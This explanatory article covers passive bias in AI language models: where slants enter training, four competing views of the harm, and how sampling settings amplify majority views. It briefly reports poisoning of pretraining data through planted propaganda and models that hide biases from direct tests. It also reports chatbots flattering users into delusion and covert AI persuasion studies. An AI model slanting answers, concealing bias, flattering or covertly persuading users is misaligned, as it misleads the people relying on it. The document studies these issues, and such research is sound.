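# Passive bias in AI systems: how slants in training data and human feedback reach users, and what growing reliance on AI means for society

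## What passive bias is and where it can enter an AI system

Passive bias is a systematic slant that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquires, without anyone intending it, from its data or from people's judgements of its answers. It mainly concerns language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and many writing assistants. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and the model learns habits of emphasis from that writing as well as grammar and facts.

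An AI-generated summary of the 1919 Seattle general strike shows passive bias in practice. In February of that year, about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days in the first general strike in the United States. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to summarise the strike as a historian and teacher, with no instruction to take a side. The facts in the summary were accurate, but its framing leaned liberal, in the American sense. People who read default summaries of this kind had slightly more liberal opinions afterwards than people who read Wikipedia.

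A text can be accurate and still slanted, because the facts it has to include may take up little of it. For a companion study, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, gave ChatGPT five factual questions about the strike, with the answers, and asked for a 500-word overview that covered them. The answers take up only a few sentences. The rest can focus on the strikers' grievances or on the disruption of the city, and a reader who sees only one version has no way to notice the slant. Readers can also come across such text without opening a chatbot. When Karell and colleagues searched Google for the name of the strike, an AI-written overview appeared at the top of the results.

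### What the term covers

"Passive bias" is not a standard term. Shu and colleagues distinguish "latent" bias from "prompting" bias, which a user asks for. Other researchers describe bias as inherited, as in the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Latent bias, unlike passive bias, includes leanings that the developer built in on purpose, as long as the user did not request them.

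They belong under deliberate slant, which a developer, a user or a deployer (the company that builds a product on the model) introduces through training or instructions. Deliberate and passive slant can be hard to separate. In July 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, changed its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok then produced racist and antisemitic posts. Although xAI chose the instruction, it is much less likely that anyone there chose the posts. Propaganda is also hard to classify. Brookings' *Detecting and mitigating bias in natural language processing* points out that the web text developers collect includes influence operations and political advertising. Somebody slanted that material deliberately, but for human readers, so when a developer collects it unknowingly, the resulting slant in the model is passive. Sharma's *It's a feature, not a bug*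 describes "dataset poisoning" as planting false or biased text to corrupt a model. That slant is deliberate because the model is the target.

Passive bias differs from random error. If you ask a chatbot the same question twenty times, the emphasis will vary a little; if it varies in all directions, the answers have no slant on average. Emory and Grossman (2026) explain in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* that scattered mistakes in a large dataset tend to cancel out, whereas a badly calibrated sensor pushes every reading the same way. Passive bias resembles the sensor's error. A single answer can hardly reveal it, so researchers rely on audits, in which they put many matched questions to a model and look for systematic differences.

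A slant can also exist without any falsehood. A fact-checker would have found nothing to correct in the summary that Shu and colleagues studied, whereas anyone could look up the date if a chatbot wrongly placed the Seattle strike in 1920.

The journalist and lecturer Paul Bradshaw argues in *Why I'm no longer saying AI is "biased"*, on the Online Journalism Blog, that the phrase "AI is biased" is misleading because a biased person has beliefs and interests, whereas a statistical model has no motives. This is a fair objection to treating a model as a partisan, but it doesn't settle whether the model's answers are slanted.

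### From collected text to a finished answer

An answer is the product of several stages of work, and a slant can enter at any of them.

Developers first assemble a training corpus, a large collection of text mostly from the web. The corpus for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 held around 500 billion words, which Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, equates to some 56,000 years of human reading. Even a corpus this large is a selection, because developers choose sources and filter out pages they judge to be poor. The choice of texts can itself introduce bias. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, call this "data selection bias" and show, for instance, that Wikipedia has far more articles on sport, music and places than on literature, economics or history.

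The next stage is pretraining, in which the model adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the text in the corpus well. This process favours whatever is common in the corpus. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* predicts that majority accounts of history will crowd out minority ones because they appear more often, without political intent on anyone's part.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, which uses worked examples, written rules and human feedback. For the feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score answers, and developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer a certain tone or outlook, the scores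 will carry that preference into the assistant. The reward model can be another source of bias because developers usually build it from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces differences in the values that reward models favour back to the pretrained models they were built from.

The deployer then adds instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which often assign it a role. Bradshaw shows students that ChatGPT interprets a request for five story ideas as a request for fiction, and that the response changes when the prompt first tells the model that it is a journalist. A company that picks a role for its friendly tone may also introduce an outlook associated with that role. The assigned role did not explain the liberal framing in the strike summary, because Shu and colleagues found the same framing when they dropped the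 role of historian and teacher. Instructions meant to suppress a model's biases are also unreliable. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds in *Bias after Prompting*, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people.

Finally, many chatbots search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input. These pages strongly influence the answer, so the ranking of the search results can slant it regardless of what the model learned earlier. The earlier stages still affect the answer too. Sharoff notes that a model can override the documents it is given, since it draws on a far broader range of language than a few pages contain.

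### Biased compared with what

Calling an answer biased implies a comparison. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* says that bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard", which can be statistical, moral, legal or social. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define biases more specifically as "violations of a symmetry standard", meaning that two things are treated differently when the standard requires treating them alike. Not every such difference is a fault. A language model may associate "male" more strongly than "female" with both "prostate" and "doctor". Waters and Honenberger accept the first association because it reflects anatomy but reject the second as unfair.

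The baseline, the standard against which bias is measured, is easy to overlook. The strike experiment used Wikipedia as its baseline, so it found only that GPT-4o's default summaries moved readers in a liberal direction relative to Wikipedia's. A critic who thinks Wikipedia's articles lean conservative could accept that result and still consider the model's summaries more neutral.

Four baselines recur in arguments about language models, and they differ even on a single question, such as whether raising the minimum wage eliminates jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that research has found that moderate rises eliminate few jobs, while seven in ten people tell pollsters that such rises eliminate many. Suppose also that a chatbot replies, accurately, that moderate rises have eliminated few jobs, that they help the lowest paid, and that staff stay longer in their posts.

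Measured against accuracy, the reply passes. The baseline here is the best available evidence, and nothing in the reply departs from it.

Testing whether a model treats people equally requires comparing two replies. An auditor might send the same question twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. If the reply to the woman is simpler and leaves out the figures, the model fails, even if both replies are accurate. It passes if the replies match, no matter how one-sided they are.

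This reply does worse if the baseline is the spread of public opinion, which means comparing the views a model expresses with the views a population holds. Seven in ten people expect heavy job losses, a view the reply does not express. A model could match this baseline by predicting heavy job losses in seven answers out of ten, but those seven answers would be wrong on the evidence we have supposed.

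An even-handed reply presents each side's case fairly. The reply on minimum wages gives two arguments for raising them and none against, so it is not even-handed. Adding a passage on employers who cut hours or raise prices could fix this. But a reply that gives both sides equal space still doesn't reflect a public split seven to three.

Two people can therefore agree on exactly what a reply says and still disagree about whether it is biased, without either being confused. For some questions the choice of baseline is clear, as with the date of a strike, where the answer only has to be accurate. But evidence cannot settle whether the strikers were justified, and there the disagreement over baselines becomes part of the political dispute.

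### The early evidence

Research on inherited slants predates chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test for people, to a machine. The test measures how quickly a person can pair words. Most people pair "rose" with "caress" faster than with "filth", and the difference in speed indicates an association. A machine has no comparable reaction time, so the study measured the distance between words instead. It used GloVe, a program that gives every word a position in a mathematical space, so that words which appear in similar contexts lie close together. The positions came from 840 billion words of web text.

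The team found every human bias it looked for. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and European American names were closer to them than African American names were. Women's names were closer to words about family, and men's names were closer to words about careers. Some of these patterns also described the world accurately. Narayanan explained in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that, for 50 occupations, the team could predict the share of women among American workers from the position of the occupation's name alone. Such statistics cause problems when a system applies them to one person. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* records that Google Translate turned the Turkish for "o is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" and the Turkish for "o is a nurse" into "she is a nurse".

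Narayanan concluded that removing such associations from a model makes it worse at capturing meaning, and that developers should instead control how the model acts on them. Many later researchers have resisted this conclusion. In a comment on the post, a reader named Harald Korneliussen worried that a text attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it once the text entered a corpus. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports a similar effect. Chatbots given scientific reports on loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, then showed loss aversion themselves, even when the text explicitly described it as a bias. The stronger the effect in the report, the stronger it was in the model. The reports were part of the prompt, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model is trained on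 such texts.

Caliskan and colleagues had treated web text as a record of a culture. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) examined whose culture it records. OpenAI had built the corpus for GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys found that at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. One widely used corpus was filtered to exclude any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex. Such a filter also removes pages that gay and transgender people write for one another. Bender and colleagues concluded that size alone does not make a corpus diverse, and that the dominant view is the most likely to be kept at every step. They also warned of "value-lock", in which a model preserves the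 attitudes of the years its text came from while society's attitudes change.

This was chiefly an argument about who gets into the corpus, not about how far the mix of writers determines any particular answer. Bender and colleagues expected English-language web text to over-represent white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, yet GPT-4o's summary of the strike leaned liberal, which the simplest version of the theory does not easily explain. Perhaps the corpus holds other slants as well, or perhaps post-training changed the direction of the slant.

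Recent studies differ on which stage of training introduces bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) names the 2017 and 2021 papers among the sources of a general assumption that models inherit their biases from the corpus, but reports that bias about international conflicts enters during post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining mostly determined cognitive biases (systematic quirks of judgement such as loss aversion), and that later tuning changed them much less. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers politicians, countries and companies, models tuned to follow instructions showed somewhat less bias than models that had only been pretrained. The three studies measured different slants, so all of them may be right, and the origin of a bias may depend on what the bias is about.

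## Four views of how serious the problem is

People who read GPT-4o's summary of the Seattle strike were slightly more liberal afterwards than those who read Wikipedia's account. How serious this is depends partly on what happens next. If later models learn from what those readers write, the slant could become permanent. If every chatbot tells the story in the same way, other accounts could disappear, whichever side they favour. Perhaps OpenAI could have removed the slant but did not. Or the slant may hardly matter, because few people ask a chatbot about the strike and those who do might otherwise have read something worse.

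Each of these possibilities has advocates. Their views partly overlap, and a person can hold more than one, but they differ on where the harm lies and therefore on how to remedy it.

### Entrenchment

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that language models make human prejudice stronger and harder to see. Banaji, a psychologist at Harvard, is known for research on implicit bias, meaning associations that affect people's judgements even when they sincerely reject them. The argument has five premises:

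1. Language models absorb the biases of the people whose text and judgements they learn from.
2. Later training hides many of these biases without removing them.
3. Models exaggerate the biases they absorb, and newer models often do so more than older ones.
4. People who work with a biased model adopt its preferences.
5. Their decisions and writing become training data for the next model, so the bias compounds.

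The claim that training hides bias draws on research about people, who may reject a stereotype and still act on it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues think that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to fit a model to human preferences, creates the same inconsistency in models. A model learns to give the unbiased answer when a question mentions race or body weight, but the old association still affects its other answers. They cite an experiment in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly, but gave speakers of African American English lower-status jobs when dialect was the only clue to race. If they are right, training a model to pass the usual tests for prejudice may only make the prejudice harder to find.

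Marin-Llobet and colleagues reject the common reply that models merely mirror their training data, which would mean that cleaner data would solve the problem. They argue that many biases are larger in models than in people, and that some have no evident source in the data. For example, models prefer text that other models wrote, and in selection tasks they have developed preferences between entirely new groups, about which no stereotypes existed. These cases weaken the reply, but they also complicate the entrenchment view, because a model cannot have taken a bias about a new group from society.

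The hiring experiments they cite suggest that people adopt a model's preferences more readily when its bias is moderate than when it is extreme. Participants followed a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was blatant.

A slant can also escape notice because the reader does not know who wrote the original text. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, describes a *Nature* article by researchers at five American universities, who found text scripted by China's Publicity Department in common training datasets. Across 37 countries, they also found that models portrayed governments more favourably in the national language where the state controlled more of the media. They write that a model "severs information and opinion from their source". Someone reading a state newspaper can see who publishes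 it and discount its claims, but the same claims in a chatbot's answer look like neutral information. The researchers suspect that the slant results from ordinary training rather than deliberate manipulation, which would make it passive bias. They also warn that governments could start to publish with training data in mind.

The premise that biased decisions end up in the next model's training data has the least support of the five. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite no direct evidence for it. They report that many biases have grown from one generation of models to the next, but they link some of that growth to the models' increasing size, an explanation that doesn't require people's biased decisions to feed back into training.

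Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, show mathematically how such a loop could work. They start from the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread. Each person begins with an independent, imperfect estimate of some quantity. In every round, each person replaces that estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI system, which learns from everyone's current beliefs and gives a single answer back to them:

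*AI's next answer:* a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·Σ αᵢ·pᵢ(t)

*Person i's next belief:* pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)·Σ Tᵢⱼ·pⱼ(t) + βᵢ·a(t)

Here, a is the AI's answer and pᵢ is what person i believes. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly that person's beliefs count in the training data, Tᵢⱼ measures how much person i listens to person j, and βᵢ measures how much person i relies on the AI. The number ρ is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means rapid retraining. Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same belief. The "learning gap" is the distance between that shared belief and the plain average of the original estimates, which is the best estimate the available information allows.

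Suppose four people in five belong to a majority whose estimates average 10, and the rest to a minority whose estimates average 20, so the plain average is 12. The majority gives the minority only 5% of its attention, while the minority gives the majority 45%. Without AI, everyone settles on 11, because the majority has too much influence. Now suppose everyone gives half their weight to an AI that retrains quickly (ρ = 0.1). If its training data represent the two groups in proportion to their size, the shared belief moves to about 11.6, which is closer to the plain average. If the majority supplies 95% of the data, the shared belief moves to about 10.7, which is worse than having no AI.

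A developer who knew exactly who listens to whom could choose good weights, but no developer knows this. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a range of weights would improve learning across all plausible social networks if the AI retrains slowly. No such range exists if it retrains fast enough, because the AI is then learning from beliefs it has already shaped. Giving the minority extra weight helps in moderately segregated societies but can backfire in highly segregated ones.

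This partly supports the entrenchment view. In the model, feedback can make an error permanent, but beliefs still settle on a single value instead of drifting further from the truth with every generation, which is what Marin-Llobet and colleagues fear.

### Loss of variety

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one AI system for everyone with several local ones, each trained on data from people who know about a particular topic. The local systems improved learning in every environment they considered, because an error about one topic did not spread to the others. Replacing them with the single system made learning worse on at least one topic.

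For some researchers, this kind of concentration is the main danger, and they would worry about it even if no single answer had a detectable slant. Their premises are roughly these:

1. A few similar models now answer questions that many different people and publications used to answer.
2. Models favour common answers, so different users receive much the same one.
3. A society needs independent judgement and effort to catch its errors and to learn anything new.
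4. Each user can therefore gain from AI while society as a whole loses.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) attributes the sameness of model output to pretraining, which draws models towards common patterns even after post-training. People who write and think with a model adopt its patterns, and their own text becomes more uniform. The paper argues that homogenisation then turns "from a passive bias into a structurally reinforced influence". An ordinary audit could miss this if it checks only the average answer, which can be right even when every answer is the same.

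Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farming a single crop. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that shared algorithmic advice can benefit each person who follows it and still make society worse off. To illustrate one version of this worry, suppose that ten employers each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting the same good applicant. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject her about once in ten million cases. If they all adopt one algorithm that wrongly rejects good applicants one time in ten, each employer's error rate falls by half, but all ten employers now reject the same one in ten good applicants.

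The example assumes that human recruiters make unrelated mistakes. If they share prejudices, they too will reject the same people, and the algorithm will look less bad by comparison. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes such systematic exclusion more likely. They accept that some objections to monoculture have force, but conclude that none is decisive against it in general. This is a notable change of emphasis for Raghavan, who, with Kleinberg, helped start the debate in 2021.

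*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a more drastic possibility, in which people stop producing the knowledge that everyone relies on. In the paper's model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for instance, has to understand how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can afford. People usually acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort, such as taking a course in finance. What they learn about their own situation benefits only them, but some of what they learn about finance adds to the community's shared stock of general knowledge.

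An AI agent that gives good personal recommendations leaves people with much less reason to make the effort to learn. Each user still decides well and saves time. But users do not consider that their learning also benefited other people, and as they learn less, the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks. Since general knowledge helps make personal learning worthwhile, people then have even less reason to learn. If people cut back on learning sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, the only stable outcome is one in which general knowledge disappears.

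In this model, a more accurate agent makes collapse more likely, and welfare is highest at some intermediate level of accuracy. An agent could have this effect and still pass an audit for slant. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, therefore describes a policy that would begin with a temporary moratorium on AI agents and then permanently cap their accuracy. But Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also find that better pooling of what people already know always raises welfare, and AI can do that too, so the model is not a case against all AI.

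*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that summaries of the model often leave out its conditions, above all the assumption that people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. There are some signs of such a reduction. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar point to lower activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, but a decline on one site is far from the disappearance of general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to how the model treats generations. Each generation consists of identical people who make a single choice about effort, and generations never overlap, so the model has no grandparents. Robbins argues that including them would change the central results.

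It is also unclear how much variety AI has removed so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that programming contest entries had become more alike in wording, but found no such change in contestants' approaches. If this holds elsewhere, studies that measure similarity of phrasing will overstate the loss of variety in ideas.

### Developers' choices

On 1 December 2026, US Vice-President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major AI model of building their own secular and progressive views into its answers (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). President Trump had made similar complaints and had signed an executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Schaul (2026) notes in the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that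 the order made Democrats fear that AI models would tilt to the right.

Molloy (2026) replied to Vance in *The Right's “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, published in the *New Republic*, a left-leaning magazine. Molloy complains that Vance overlooks Elon Musk, the one owner "who's been caught doing it". Vance and Molloy are political opponents, but both hold the people who run AI companies responsible for their models' output.

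The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, puts the concern in more general terms. If a handful of companies controlled the models that everyone uses, they could choose which deep-seated biases to correct and which to ignore, and they could add new ones. This suggests an argument against the very idea of passive bias:

1. Developers can change how a model answers through post-training and instructions, whatever the corpus contains.
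2. They test their models before release, so they can find out which slants remain.
3. To leave a known slant in place is as much a choice as to add one.
4. To call such a slant "passive" hides the choice and excuses the people who made it.

Some evidence does connect models' political slant with their makers. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* on a comparison of 19 models by Tijl De Bie of Ghent University and colleagues. Western models tended to portray champions of liberal values more favourably, while Chinese models tended to favour figures associated with state stability. De Bie concludes that choosing a model means choosing "a particular ideological lens".

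However, a model's resemblance to its country does not prove that anyone intended it. Chinese and American developers may also train their models on different text, and the *Nature* article shows that state media can influence models without any decision by their developers. De Bie's team found that the same model often leaned differently in Chinese and in English, which a company's political preferences do not easily explain.

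Differences between companies in one country are better evidence. In the *Post*'s test, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, whereas Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Whatever training data the two companies used, a developer can evidently produce a model that usually gives both sides.

The evidence on Musk's Grok is mixed. De Bie's team found that it tended towards conservative nationalism, as one would expect if owners determine a model's politics, but Schaul reports that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews gives an example from X, Musk's social network, where users asked Grok about a video of an immigration agent shooting a driver in Minneapolis. Grok answered that the agent had not been justified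 in using lethal force, which displeased many of Musk's conservative followers. These findings are compatible if Grok is to the right of its American rivals but still left of centre. In that case, Musk's company has moved the model somewhat to the right from a starting point it did not choose.

The weakest premise is that developers can find out which slants remain. If Marin-Llobet and colleagues are right that ordinary tests miss hidden biases, a developer may release a slanted model in good faith. But once the developer knows about a slant, "passive" describes only how the slant got there. Marin-Llobet and colleagues think models inherit most of their biases, but they still want developers to share legal liability for them, much as a manufacturer of mouldy drywall shares liability with the builder who installs it.

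People who blame developers also disagree about what developers should do. Trump's order requires neutrality. De Bie thinks neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because every answer has to emphasise something. He would treat AI companies more like newspapers, which nobody expects to be free of values, and would use regulation to prevent monopolies.

### Overstated danger

Newspapers, social media and other sources have slants of their own. In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams mainly compares language models with social media. Social media took influence away from experts and established gatekeepers, but Williams argues that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

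Several journalists have made similar arguments. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who groups chatbots with radio and television, which favoured elites and experts, rather than with TikTok and the printing press. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) and The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* suggest that chatbots could help restore a shared picture of reality.

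With the work of political scientists who study persuasion, the case runs as follows:

1. The proper comparison is with what people would otherwise read or watch.
2. AI companies compete to be accurate and useful, so their models lean towards evidence and expert opinion.
3. Chatbots can explain that opinion patiently and politely, which makes them good at correcting false beliefs.
4. Most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, and lasting changes of opinion are rare, so any remaining slant does little harm.

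The argument about competition is that AI companies have different incentives from social networks. A social network earns money from attention, and outrage attracts attention. An AI company hopes to sell expert-level intelligence, and a chatbot that gave partisan or false answers would be worth less to customers and would expose the company to lawsuits. Roper doubts that these incentives are enough. He objects that AI companies are gatekeepers too, with less interest in challenging the powerful than the average media company has, and that their models learn from the same prejudiced material that circulates on social media.

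Williams thinks that chatbots' manner gives them an advantage over human experts. According to the Ukrainian website Hvylya, he argues that they can answer a sceptic's particular questions without tiring and without the condescension that makes many people resent experts. Chatbots would have the same advantage when conveying an expert consensus that turned out to be wrong.

The claim that chatbots correct false beliefs is in tension with the claim that they change few minds. If people rarely have conversations in which a chatbot's slant could mislead them, they also rarely have ones in which it could correct them. Williams avoids this problem because he expects AI to affect opinion only "at the margin". He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the media would.

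In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) are also sceptical of large effects. They expect most people to keep reading little political news, and AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) supports this with a field experiment in which eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. The effect was small because the chatbots had few natural openings, though they were persuasive enough when they had one. Their persuasiveness fits the finding in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

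These results apply only partly to passive bias. Velez and colleagues tested a deliberate slant on a single policy, universal basic income. A passive slant can affect many subjects at once, including some that people ask chatbots about far more often than basic income. It can also affect the screening of job applicants, where it can cause harm without changing anyone's political views. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for states that control AI development, since those states could embed their preferred narratives in the models.

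Matthews's version of the optimistic case also directly conflicts with the loss-of-variety view. He calls language models a "converging" medium because they give nearly everyone the same account of the facts, and he mostly welcomes this after years of social media driving people apart. His precedent is American network television, which gave the country a shared reality between the 1950s and the 1990s. He acknowledges that this reality was limited and slanted. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. Matthews is also unsure how far the convergence goes, since chatbots sometimes flatter individual users to the point of supporting their delusions.

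### Where the views disagree

Evidence against one view does not necessarily support another. If newer models proved less biased than older ones, that would undermine a premise of the entrenchment view but not the concern about variety, which does not depend on bias. If people ignored most of what chatbots tell them, every view except the optimistic one would be weaker. The table shows what each view predicts on the main points in dispute.

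| Question | Entrenchment | Loss of variety | Developers' choices | Overstated danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the slant come from? | Society's text and judgements, which models then exaggerate | The tendency of models to favour common answers | Post-training and instructions, including decisions to leave a slant alone | Largely expert opinion, which companies have commercial reasons to follow |
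| How much of it reaches ordinary answers? | A great deal, often in forms that direct questions miss | Single answers may look fine; the sameness appears across many | As much as each developer allows, so companies' models should differ | Little on questions of fact |
| Do people take it on? | Yes, especially when the bias is moderate | Yes, and they also make less effort to learn for themselves | Yes, which is why control of the models matters | Seldom, because few conversations give it an opening |
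| Does it change decisions about people? | Yes, in hiring, lending and medicine | The same people may lose out everywhere | Yes, where developers leave known biases in place | Its advocates mostly discuss public opinion instead |
| Do small shifts add up? | Yes, as biased decisions return as training data | Yes, even when every individual user gains | Yes, if a few companies dominate | Not much, compared with political and economic forces |
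| How does AI compare with the sources it replaces? | Worse, if its biases are stronger and better hidden | Possibly better for each user, but worse for society | It depends on the owner, as with newspapers | Better than social media |
| What would help? | Independent tests for hidden bias, backed by regulation | Several specialised systems, and incentives for people to keep learning | Openness about a model's leanings, and either competition or rules on neutrality | Continued competition on accuracy, and limits on state control |

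## How slants in collected text reach a model's answers

The entrenchment and loss-of-variety views both assume that whatever is common in a training corpus becomes common in a model's answers. Simple arithmetic shows why pretraining tends to have this effect. It is much harder to show that the corpus explains a particular commercial chatbot's slant, because companies do not disclose exactly what they train on.

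### Why a model repeats what is common

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, a program runs the model on a passage from the corpus, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that followed, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable.

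The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so confident mistakes cost the most. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that begin "The strike was", of which 60 continue with "justified" and 40 with "reckless". If the model gives "justified" a probability of p and "reckless" the rest, its average penalty is:

*Average penalty:* L(p) = −0.6·ln p − 0.4·ln(1 − p)

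The penalty is 0.693 if the model gives each of the two words a probability of 0.5, and 0.984 if it gives "justified" a probability of 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.673, when the probability of "justified" is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus, whatever they are.

The calculation does not take into account whether the strike was justified. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability means "typical, not correct".

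A model turns each context into a list of numbers, and contexts with similar continuations get similar lists. Aboulalaâ explains that what the model learns in one context therefore carries over to contexts that were not in its training data. This makes the model useful, because users rarely repeat a passage from the corpus word for word, but it also means that slants in the corpus can affect answers about new subjects. If most articles about strikes focus on the workers' grievances, the model may do the same when a user asks about a strike that no article in the corpus mentions.

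### How a model can exaggerate its corpus

Even a model that matched its corpus perfectly would need a rule for choosing words from its probabilities, and the usual rules favour whatever most texts say. Suppose 60% of texts say X, 40% say Y, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. If the program draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, X appears in 60% of answers. If it always picks the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding, X appears in every answer.

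A setting called temperature allows for something in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives:

*X:* 0.6² = 0.36

*Y:* 0.4² = 0.16

*Share of answers that say X:* 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69

The majority has grown from 60% of the corpus to 69% of the answers, although the model's knowledge of the corpus was perfect.

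Programs also commonly discard unlikely words before drawing. They keep the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to some threshold, often 90% or 95%. Developers have good reason to do this, because one implausible word could send the rest of an answer astray. Aboulalaâ estimates that such words typically have a combined probability of a few per cent. At 3%, a 500-word answer would almost certainly contain at least one. But the rule also removes some views that are merely uncommon. If three views have shares of 60%, 35% and 5%, the first two together exceed a threshold of 90%, so the third never appears.

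A view also gains influence when its supporters all word it the same way. Suppose 40 texts praise a policy with the same phrase, while 60 criticise it with ten different phrases, each used in six texts. The phrase of praise is then more common than any single criticism. If each phrase counts as one choice, a model at T = 1 praises the policy 40% of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure is 0.4² / (0.4² + 10 × 0.06²), or about 82%, and with greedy decoding the model always praises the policy. A government or company that repeats one phrase can therefore influence a model more than a larger number of people who write independently.

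In practice the exaggeration can be much smaller. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, gave 78.6% of its stories a female protagonist at a temperature of 1 and 81.7% with greedy decoding. If each story depended on one choice between two words, greedy decoding would have made every protagonist a woman. But it gives the same story each time for the same prompt, so the 81.7% must be a share of different prompts. Presumably some prompts nearly always led to a woman and others to a man, and greedy decoding made the protagonist's gender more predictable for each prompt without changing the overall balance much.

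### What makes a text frequent

A claim can be common in a corpus without being common among people, because its frequency there depends largely on how easily a crawler, the program that collects web pages, can reach the text and how often other sites copy it. Waight, Yang and colleagues note in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that state-owned news outlets often have no paywall, whereas independent newspapers increasingly restrict access and some, such as the *New York Times*, are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Publishers that keep their articles out also reduce their influence on the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that people can feasibly plant text in a corpus by posting it in public discussion sections on other people's websites, though how much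 remains depends on the developers' filters.

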